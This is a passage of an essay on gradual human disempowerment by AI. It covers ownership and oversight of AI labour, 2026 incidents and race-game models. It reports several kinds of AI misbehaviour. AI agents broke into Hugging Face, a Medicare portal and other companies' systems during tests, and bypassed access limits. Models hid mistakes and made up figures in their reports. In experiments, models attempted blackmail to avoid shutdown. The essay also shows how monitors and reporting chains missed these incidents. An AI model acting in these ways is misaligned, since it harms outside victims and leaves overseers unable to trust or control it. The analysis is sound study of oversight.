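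Millidge expects people to live much better than they do now for decades or even centuries, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. He thinks their survival after that depends on how fiercely AI systems compete for resources that people also need. He is therefore predicting relative disempowerment, with absolute disempowerment as a later possibility.

Both defenders in the original debate challenge the property assumption. One, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, accepts that AI systems may have no strong legal rights, but expects them to hold a great deal of power in practice and thinks this assumption will be the first to fail. The other suggests that an AI system could work through a person who lends it a bank account and a legal identity, or manage assets for owners who are not involved in its decisions and are happy with the arrangement. But such owners are presumably still getting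 their money. To make them poor, the AI system would have to stop paying them and ignore their complaints, and then it would no longer be intent-aligned.

The depletion of water and air at the end of Critch's story is a more promising example, because it could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Each company uses only a little of the water, so an owner who cuts back alone loses money and saves almost none of it. Once the water is gone, no amount of money can buy it back. Critch put the chance of human extinction this century from a race to the bottom on control and safety at 10% or more, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single AI system.

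One of his readers objected that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were about to die along with everyone else. These leaders are few enough to bargain with each other, and they can force companies to slow down. The objection is strong when the danger is that obvious. An owner who won't lose customers for the sake of small suppliers might well accept losing them to save her own life, especially if her rivals have the same reason to stop.

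## Whether owners know what their AI systems are doing

Leaders can stop AI labour to save their own lives only if they know their lives are in danger. The critics expect owners to know, but the defender who co-wrote the 2025 paper replies that owners aren't very aware even now. The defender has little idea what the companies they own shares in are doing, and suspects that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their own companies. The defender is unsure whether the speed and scale of AI systems will make them easier or harder to oversee than people.

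### Why owners know so little already

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership and control in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). As a company grows, its shares spread among so many people that none holds enough to direct it. Managers then run the company, although they own little of it. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and that these manager-controlled companies held 58% of the group's wealth. Shareholders in these companies had given up control in return for an asset they could easily sell.

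A small shareholder also has good reason not to find out more. If she owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, and a week of her questions raises its value by $1 million, her shares gain one cent.

An agency problem arises when a principal hires an agent to make decisions for her and the agent wants something different. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed its costs in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A manager who owns a whole company pays for every dollar he wastes. If he owns 5% of it, he pays five cents of each dollar and the other shareholders pay the rest. Owners can spend money on monitoring him, and he can spend money on proving that he is trustworthy. Past a certain point, though, more monitoring costs more than it saves, so a sensible owner accepts some loss and chooses not to know everything the manager does.

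AI labour could make this problem smaller. An intent-aligned system isn't trying to get a bonus or a bigger office. A company can also record everything done by its AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), including much of the reasoning they write down as they work, which gives it fuller records than any employer has for human staff.

But somebody has to read the records. Anthropic has counted about 30,000 of its AI agents at work at once. If checking one agent's day took a person an hour, checking them all would take 3,750 people working eight hours a day. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to rate who led the research, so they give only a rough idea of the scale. Still, a person who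 supervises research led by an AI system probably knows less about it than one who planned it.

### What is lost on the way up

Information about AI labour may have to pass from the AI worker through an AI manager, an executive and the board before it reaches the shareholders.

An AI system's report on its own work can be wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published six cases of unwanted behaviour by its models. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, some models hid mistakes from the user in their summaries, and one made up figures it had failed to find. The critics assume that developers can prevent gross lying of this kind. Six published cases are weak evidence of how common it is, and OpenAI did catch them, but a manager who had only the summaries would have been misled.

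An AI manager has to reduce thousands of reports to something a person can read, and it may leave out whatever nobody told it to look for. OpenAI monitors its agents partly by having AI systems check their written reasoning. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the company used what it learned to make these monitors better at catching the same types of behaviour. This should help with repeats, but it doesn't show that the monitors would catch new types. OpenAI has also said that its newest model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

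Executives may not learn what their AI systems are doing even when their staff know. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were bypassing restrictions, including limits on internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know what the team had seen in May. They had the affected software rebuilt and let the evaluations resume, and the break-in at Hugging Face began less than a week later.

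Executives sometimes dismiss warnings about poor monitoring. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article republished by DT Next, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the break-in, warning that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes security reports seriously. If the employees' account is right, the pressure to release on time also reduced what the company knew about its models, because better monitoring would have taken time.

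Directors depend on what executives choose to tell them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that the chief executive, Sam Altman, gave them inaccurate information about safety processes more than once, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board 'Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch'* reports her account and the reply of the later chair, Bret Taylor, who said an independent review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security. Toner voted for the dismissal, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but Taylor's reply concerns why the board acted and doesn't address what it had known. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new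 controls.

Outside investigators can give a board or the public a second view if they are free to choose what they examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, but only the events of July 7 to 13. The warnings of May and June came before that period.

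Shareholders are the last to learn what a company's AI systems have done. Google's model Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026. Google saw no need for a public announcement because the companies had not been harmed, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It confirmed the breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal had written about them. Until then, ordinary shareholders in Google's parent company, Alphabet, had no public statement from Google about the breaches.

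### When profits are a good enough guide

The critics can accept nearly all of this and still say it doesn't matter, because companies serve their shareholders even when the shareholders aren't watching. This works when bad management lowers profits. If managers waste money, analysts notice the results, the share price falls, and the board may replace the managers. Shareholders need to know only that profits are down, and can leave the reasons to people paid to find them.

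The reply fails when the harm doesn't show in profits. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed. Since they hadn't complained, sued or cancelled a contract, an investor who studied only Anthropic's accounts would not have learned of the breaches.

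Owners who rely on profits to spot a problem can also learn of it too late. Suppose a bank's AI system lends to people who will default three years later. For the first two years the bank reports more lending and higher profits, which gives its shareholders good reason to be pleased with the system.

Gradual disempowerment might never appear in the accounts as a loss. If companies remove human oversight because doing so is profitable, a shareholder who judges her company by its profits will see each step as good news. She won't be able to tell from her dividends that people have stopped making the company's decisions.

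### How long companies took to find out

The break-ins of 2026 show roughly how far a company's knowledge can lag behind what its AI systems are doing. All dates below are from that year.

| Incident | When it happened | Company found out | Company told others | Company acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after an alert on July 19 | July 21 (public) | July 19: began stopping the evaluation |
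| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | August, by the 12th | September 10 (agency) | By October 6: new rules on telling victims |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27 (victims); July 30 (public) | July 23: stopped all cyber evaluations |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July at the latest | September 18 (public) | Date not known |
| Meta: outside systems | Not known | Not known | By August 26 (public) | Not known |
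| Anthropic: a fourth case | Not known | Not known | September (public) | Not known |

For Meta's case and Anthropic's fourth, only the time of disclosure is known. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), the testing firm Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, so Google knew by then and may have known earlier. Google confirmed the case on Friday, September 18 (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*).

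OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect its own agents with it. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI made the connection, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The software developer Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

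If 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic counted, worked without a break for nine days, they would put in about 740 years of agent time before anyone knew that something was wrong. Yet nine days is quick compared with most company investigations.

The Medicare portal publishes statistics about Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 55 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. Agency staff read the message almost 36 hours later and took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

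Anthropic's earliest breach dates from April, so the company took roughly three to four months to find it. It began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by July 24 in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Both companies already had the evidence in their records, and the delays were long because nobody had looked for it sooner.

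This supports the critics more than the dates alone suggest. A company that keeps good records of its AI labour can find out a great deal within days once it decides to look. It's less encouraging that both companies looked only because of a scandal. They also had a good idea of what to search for, because they had just seen an example in the Hugging Face incident.

The table leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. An incident from 2026 that takes two years to discover can't appear in a list compiled in October 2026, so the typical delay is probably longer than the known cases suggest. OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that it was still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

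Even after a company learns of an incident, outsiders may have to wait to hear about it. In September, OpenAI introduced deadlines of six business days for publishing incidents that are ready and twelve for those that need a small investigation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* adds that complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. The first batch of reports left out the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for over a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* attributes this to the longer timeline for complex cases. The exception is reasonable, since announcing a security hole before someone has closed it invites other attackers. But it may mean that shareholders and the public hear last about the cases in which an outsider was harmed.

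In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes a way to bypass the chain of reports. He wants every frontier company (one that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and report incidents themselves, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Evaluators with that access at OpenAI might have heard in May what the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know. But they would face the same mass of records as the company's own staff and would need AI systems to help them read it.

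### Changes that have no date

Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe would happen gradually, so it would be harder to find than a break-in, which has a victim and a time and can be searched for in records. The critic who set out the three assumptions expects people to step in when the consequences of AI labour become "obviously bad". Both defenders doubt this standard. The one who co-wrote the paper thinks incentives already lead politicians to leave some systems with plainly bad results in place. The other worries that by the time a change is obviously bad, people may be less able to recognise or resist it.

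Suppose the staff of a supermarket chain make 2% fewer of its buying decisions each month than the month before, as they come to trust the AI system that advises them. After three years they make fewer than half as many. The shareholders are content because the shops make more money. No director voted for the change, and each month's step was too small to mention, so an investigator who searched the company's records for an incident wouldn't find one.

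An owner with an honest AI adviser could learn within seconds how her company had changed in three years, as long as there were records of who made each decision. But she would have to think to ask, and a slow loss of human decision-making may never produce an event that prompts anyone to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, didn't search for break-ins until one became public.

An outside tester could settle much of this by having some of a company's AI agents commit harmless violations, such as copying a marked file to a folder they aren't allowed to use. She would record how many the monitors caught and how long the news took to reach an executive and the board. Because she knows how many she planted, she could also count the violations everybody missed, which cannot be counted from the 2026 disclosures. If companies caught nearly all of them within hours, and kept doing so as the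 number of agents grew tenfold, the critics would be right about this kind of event, but if the share caught fell with that growth, the defenders' worry about scale would be justified.

To notice slow changes, companies need to choose what to measure in advance, before anyone has a reason to argue over what counts as bad. A company could track what share of its AI systems' decisions a person reviewed, how often that person changed the result, and how many days the business could run with the systems switched off. Once a year, the directors and largest shareholders would write down their estimates of these figures before seeing the real ones. If their estimates were close, they would have the awareness the critics expect. If the estimates were far off, even though honest AI advisers were available to ask, then owners would have lost track of their AI labour without any system deceiving them.

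## Whether an owner's order to stop would be carried out

When an owner finds out what her AI systems are doing and orders them to stop, the order takes effect only if she is the legal owner, the people who run the company act on it, and the AI systems comply. Someone may also have to take over the systems' work.

### Companies without human owners

An AI system can't own property under American law, because only legal persons can, and no state treats an AI system as one. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 to prevent AI systems from becoming legal persons. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers.

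A company is a legal person, though, and an AI system could perhaps run one with no human behind it. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described how in articles published from 2014 onwards. The founder of a limited liability company writes into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a particular AI system decides, then resigns as its only member. The company can still hold a bank account and sign contracts, but nobody owns it. Under a model statute that many states follow, a company with no members for 90 days in a row must dissolve, but Bayern argued that the founder can override this rule in the operating agreement. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this, and the question seems never to have reached a court.

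If Bayern is right, such a company would have no owner to order a stop. Laws against AI personhood might not prevent this, because the company would be the legal person and the AI system only its manager. Delaware requires directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that people govern through an algorithm, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026).

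Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to make it clear who is accountable for what AI agents do. Humans would own the company and AI systems would run it. AI agents copy themselves, work in swarms and disappear, so after an accident nobody may be able to tell which system did what, or for whom. Each A-corp would have an identifiable human owner, who would give a digital certificate to an AI manager. Without the certificate, no act would legally count as the company's. The manager could pass narrower permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100, and a seller could check them in a public registry. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps.

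The proposal would give an owner a strong way to stop her AI labour, because she could pay herself all the company's assets and wind it up. But Arbel and colleagues expect that AI managers will share control only with systems that have the same goals, and that badly organised A-corps will run out of money. The survivors would then generally pursue the goals of their top AI managers, which need not be the owner's. If the company is doing well, she might choose to pay the managers by letting them use some of its assets for their own ends.

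One reply to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment is that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and without A-corps there is a good chance they would go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money, which might distort the economy less than taxing people, who can respond by working less. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or tie the size of an A-corp to its record of trustworthiness.

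Most of this reply holds only if voters can still make the state act. Kulveit and colleagues expect voters to lose that ability once the state gets its revenue from AI profits and no longer needs their work. A registry of owners would not prevent this.

### Owners in name only

A person can also legally own a company without having any control over it. One defender of the disempowerment thesis expects AI systems to gain power in this way, without strong property rights.

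Suppose a retired teacher accepts $500 a month to be registered as the owner of a trading firm that an AI system runs. He has never looked at its accounts and wouldn't know whom to call to shut it down. But if the firm comes to hold $50 million, he can get far more by claiming the money than by keeping quiet, and the courts would probably back him. An honest AI system wouldn't hide the money from him or trick him into signing it away.

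The critics have a good answer to nominal ownership as long as the owner wants the assets. Their answer is weaker if he is content with what he gets, because he then has no reason to give an order, even though it might work.

### Five days at OpenAI

In a large company, the directors can give orders, but most owners can't. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal power about as fully as a board can. A nonprofit controlled the company, and the investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

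- Friday, November 17: Four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, on the grounds that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over temporarily.
- Saturday, November 18: Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back, and talks about his return began.
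- Sunday, November 19: Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night the board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- Monday, November 20: Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. One of the signatories was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman.
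- Tuesday, November 21: Late in the evening, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, would stay.

OpenAI's directors gave way, although nobody had legally overruled them, because the staff could take their skills to Microsoft, which also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. Many employees also stood to lose money, since a planned sale of their shares was in doubt.

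The directors had ordered a change of chief executive, not a halt to AI labour, and they explained their decision badly. A board with a clear public reason might have kept more of its staff. Still, the case suggests that formal control is not enough. AI labour could strengthen such a board, because AI systems that do the staff's work won't resign to join a rival. That would help an owner who wants to stop something harmful, but it would equally help an owner who wants to do something harmful that human staff would have refused to do.

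### Who can give orders at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders, some of whom had left OpenAI, gave the company an unusual arrangement for resisting commercial pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to have five members with no financial stake in the company, who choose part of the board. The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows how the trust fits with five classes of shares. The table draws on accounts of the filing in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and on thezvi's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

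| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |

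Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, so they would win a general vote even if every public investor opposed them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the founders decides how to use that 50.1%, so four people can decide the outcome. Two of the seven are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

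The trust can't itself dismiss the chief executive. If it wanted Anthropic to stop some kind of AI labour and the management refused, it would have to replace directors until a majority of the board was willing to give the order. Others may also be able to overrule the trust. Before the prospectus, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that investors could end the arrangement by a supermajority vote. From the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He adds that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

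These rules separate the power to stop a line of work from the income it brings in. The trustees lose no income if they give up profitable work, which makes it easier for them to hold back. But the founders also each hold more than 240 million Class A shares, so they would bear part of the loss, even if they have pledged most of their wealth to charity.

Once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Shareholders who wanted a different board would then need years to replace all the directors they elect.

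Unequal voting rights are common in technology companies, and Mark Zuckerberg has extra votes at Meta. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise the issue of children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on the subject. Those shareholders were human, knew about the problem and wanted the company to act, but they didn't have enough votes to make it act.

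### When the government wants the opposite

Even when everyone in charge of a company agrees on a limit, a government may want to remove it. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the move threatened a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with military contractors.

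Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one version on August 27 as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under that law without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

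Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not ruled by November 20.

The government made Anthropic's limits expensive but didn't force the company to drop them, though it had considered doing so. Days before the designation, Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. That would have overridden the owner's decision. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Judge Lin found the proposal hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a threat.

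The punishment could still change what other owners do. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in an October brief that no company can keep a promise of safety if it may be designated for any safeguard the department dislikes, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The government had argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after delivery, but Judge Lin found that the company had no backdoor access to models inside national security systems. This finding helped Anthropic in court, but it also suggests that the company couldn't have switched those copies off remotely. It could set terms beforehand and train the model to refuse certain requests. The limit on switching copies off applies even more strongly to a company that lets anyone download its model, since it can't recall the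 copies.

Governments can also stop AI labour that an owner wants to continue. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, after it and Anthropic had agreed on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. This supports the critics' view that someone will be able to halt AI labour, though not necessarily its owner.

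### AI systems that go past their limits

AI systems may not obey an order to stop even when it reaches them. In the break-ins of 2026, models from several developers acted outside the scope people had set for them. OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests.

An AI system can go past a limit without refusing to shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both able to halt evaluations after the break-ins. An owner who controls the computers can cut off a disobedient system, at least if it runs nowhere else. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but researchers had designed those experiments to provoke such behaviour. The results show that it is possible but are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary work.

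This makes some orders more reliable than others. If the owner of the freight company tells her purchasing system to go on buying but spare small suppliers, she is setting a limit, which is the kind of order models have been breaking. Switching the whole system off depends much less on its obedience, but it leaves her company without a purchasing system.

### Going back to human work

She could ask people to do the purchasing again, if any still know how. Evidence on how quickly skills fade comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

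After the centres introduced the AI, doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

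The researchers suspect that working with AI made the doctors less attentive or less skilled when they worked without it. But nobody assigned the two periods at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. One possible sign of such a change is that in the second period doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations *with* AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Three months is also a short time, and the study can't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

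If the effect is real, it appeared quickly and among people who were still doing the job. A company that has dismissed its staff faces a bigger problem. Suppose the freight company once had fifty buyers and now keeps five to supervise the AI system. If the owner switches the system off, she can place only a tenth of her old volume, assuming each of the five can still handle as many orders as before. She has to find and train forty-five people while the remaining orders wait, and the longer other companies have automated the same work, the fewer trained buyers there are to hire.

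Owners can limit this cost by preparing for it. Airline pilots can fly by hand although autopilots do most of the flying, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to give them more practice. A company could likewise have people do some of the purchasing every week. But that practice costs money every year and helps only if the owner someday wants to stop, so it is an obvious expense to cut when a rival is cheaper. Replacing one AI system with another would often be easier than going back to people, and would be enough if the owner objects only to how the first one behaves.

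### Where the order is most likely to fail

Today an order to stop seems most likely to fail among people, before it reaches any AI system. Ordinary shareholders usually can't give one. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to fire Sam Altman, but their decision was reversed within a week. Anthropic's trust has not yet publicly shown that it can make the company do something the founders oppose. If the trust removed directors over a safety dispute and the founders used the employees' votes to overrule it, that would be strong evidence that formal authority over the people running these companies is weakening further. If the trust's decision survived, that would support the critics.

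As AI systems take over the work of managers and staff, fewer people will be able to block an owner's order, and fewer will be able to do the work if the owner stops the systems. Companies could hold drills in which they give a group of AI agents an unannounced order to stop, record how long the last one keeps working, and then run that part of the business without them for a day. If agents carried on after the order, or if the business got less done without them each year, owners would be losing the ability to stop AI labour even though their legal rights had not changed.

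## What an owner loses by holding back alone

An owner who can redirect every AI system still has to decide whether stopping is worth what she would lose. Continuing may end in a disaster that ruins her too, a selfish reason to stop that the simplest version of the incentive trap leaves out.

### A game with a shared disaster

The game below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two owners share a market worth 10, and each either holds back or presses on. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one presses on, she gets W, which is more than 5, and the other gets 10 − W. Each owner who presses on also adds q to the probability of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so the risk is q if one presses on and 2q if both do.

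If the rival holds back, the owner gets 5 by holding back too. If she presses on, she expects (1 − q) × W, which is more than 5 when q is below (W − 5)/W.

If the rival presses on, the owner expects (1 − q) × (10 − W) by holding back and (1 − 2q) × 5 by pressing on. Pressing on is better by W − 5 − qW, which is positive when q is below (W − 5)/W. This is the same threshold as before, so her best choice doesn't depend on what her rival does.

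With W = 8 the threshold is 3/8, or 37.5%. If q is 12.5%, the expected payoffs (the owner's, then the rival's) are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner holds back** | 5, 5 | 1.75, 7 |
| **Owner presses on** | 7, 1.75 | 3.75, 3.75 |

Both owners press on and run a 25% risk of losing everything, so each expects 3.75 when she could have had 5. An owner who holds back alone expects 1.75, which is 2 less than if she had pressed on, and half of the risk remains. The outcome of both pressing on gets worse as q rises towards the threshold. Just below 37.5%, both still press on, even though the probability of disaster is almost 75% and each expects only about 1.25.

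If a lead is worth less, say W = 6, the threshold falls to 16.7%. At q = 12.5% both owners still press on, but an owner who held back alone would lose only 0.25. At q = 20% each owner does better by holding back, whatever the other does, whereas with W = 8 both would still press on.

Owners act on what they believe q to be. Suppose W is 8 and the true q is 45%, but both owners think it is 10%. They press on and face a 90% chance of disaster. If an honest AI adviser convinced them of the true figure, both would stop, even without an agreement. The critics' case is therefore stronger here than in a game where everyone already knows the payoffs. But if the true q is 20%, both owners will press on even if the adviser tells them so.

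The adviser also has to convince both owners, because if only one believes the danger is high, the other presses on alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of this "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they see falling behind a rival as unacceptable. In the game, a large W has the same effect.

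All this assumes that an owner who holds back removes some of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which the shared risk cancels out of the players' calculations, so they race however large the catastrophe would be. The two-owner game gives a similar result if one reckless company is as dangerous as two. Suppose W is 8 and the probability of disaster is 60% if either owner presses on. An owner who expects her rival to press on gets 0.4 × 5 = 2 by joining in and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 by holding back. If the risk is 90%, she gets 0.5 by joining in and 0.2 by holding back, so she still joins in.

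### Races that owners don't have to run

That owner joins in only because she expects her rival to continue. If she expected the rival to hold back, a 60% risk would be enough reason for her to hold back too. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that the AI race may work this way.

Grace starts from an ordinary arms race, in which weapons cost 1 and an armed player takes 10 from an unarmed one. Each player does better by arming, whatever the other does. If building AI were certain to destroy everything, nobody would gain by building it. She puts a "safety-or-suicide race" between these cases. Once anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 and a 50% chance that the arms race goes on as usual. If nobody builds, each player gets 0. If only one builds, the builder expects −1 and the other player −10. If both build, each expects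 −6.

Each player should do what her rival does. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10. If the rival abstains, abstaining yields 0 and building yields −1. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, this pattern holds whenever the chance of doom is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% the game is an arms race, and above 90% nobody should build. In the middle range, an owner loses nothing by holding back as long as she can trust her rival to hold back too.

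Grace also describes a case in which a player should put everything into safety even though her rival puts everything into speed. In this case, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Putting everything into safety cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of her safety work also helps the rival. In Grace's model that help is worth more than the lost chance of winning, because a victory without safety work is worse than the rival's victory with some. This result assumes that the player cares how the world turns out. A shareholder who cares mainly about her company's market share would mind losing much more. Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good, and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

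An owner who stops loses the same customers whether a rival is racing for good reasons or by mistake. AI companies are racing, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race without having good reason to. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She is right that the other cities' haste doesn't make it wise to join them, and honest advisers can usefully tell owners so.

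*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting. It argues, among other things, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-owner game with W = 8 and q = 12.5%, suppose the rival will certainly press on if the owner presses on, but may hold back if she holds back. Her expected payoff from pressing on is 3.75, and she does better by holding back if the rival is at least 62% likely to hold back too. She would need some reason to expect this, though, because a rival who sees her hold back can still get 7 by pressing on alone.

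### More competitors and more information

Most races have more than two competitors, and a company can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster.

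In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Its payoff when a rival wins safely depends on the level of enmity. At enmity 1, the rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at enmity 0 it is as good as the team's own. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

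| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

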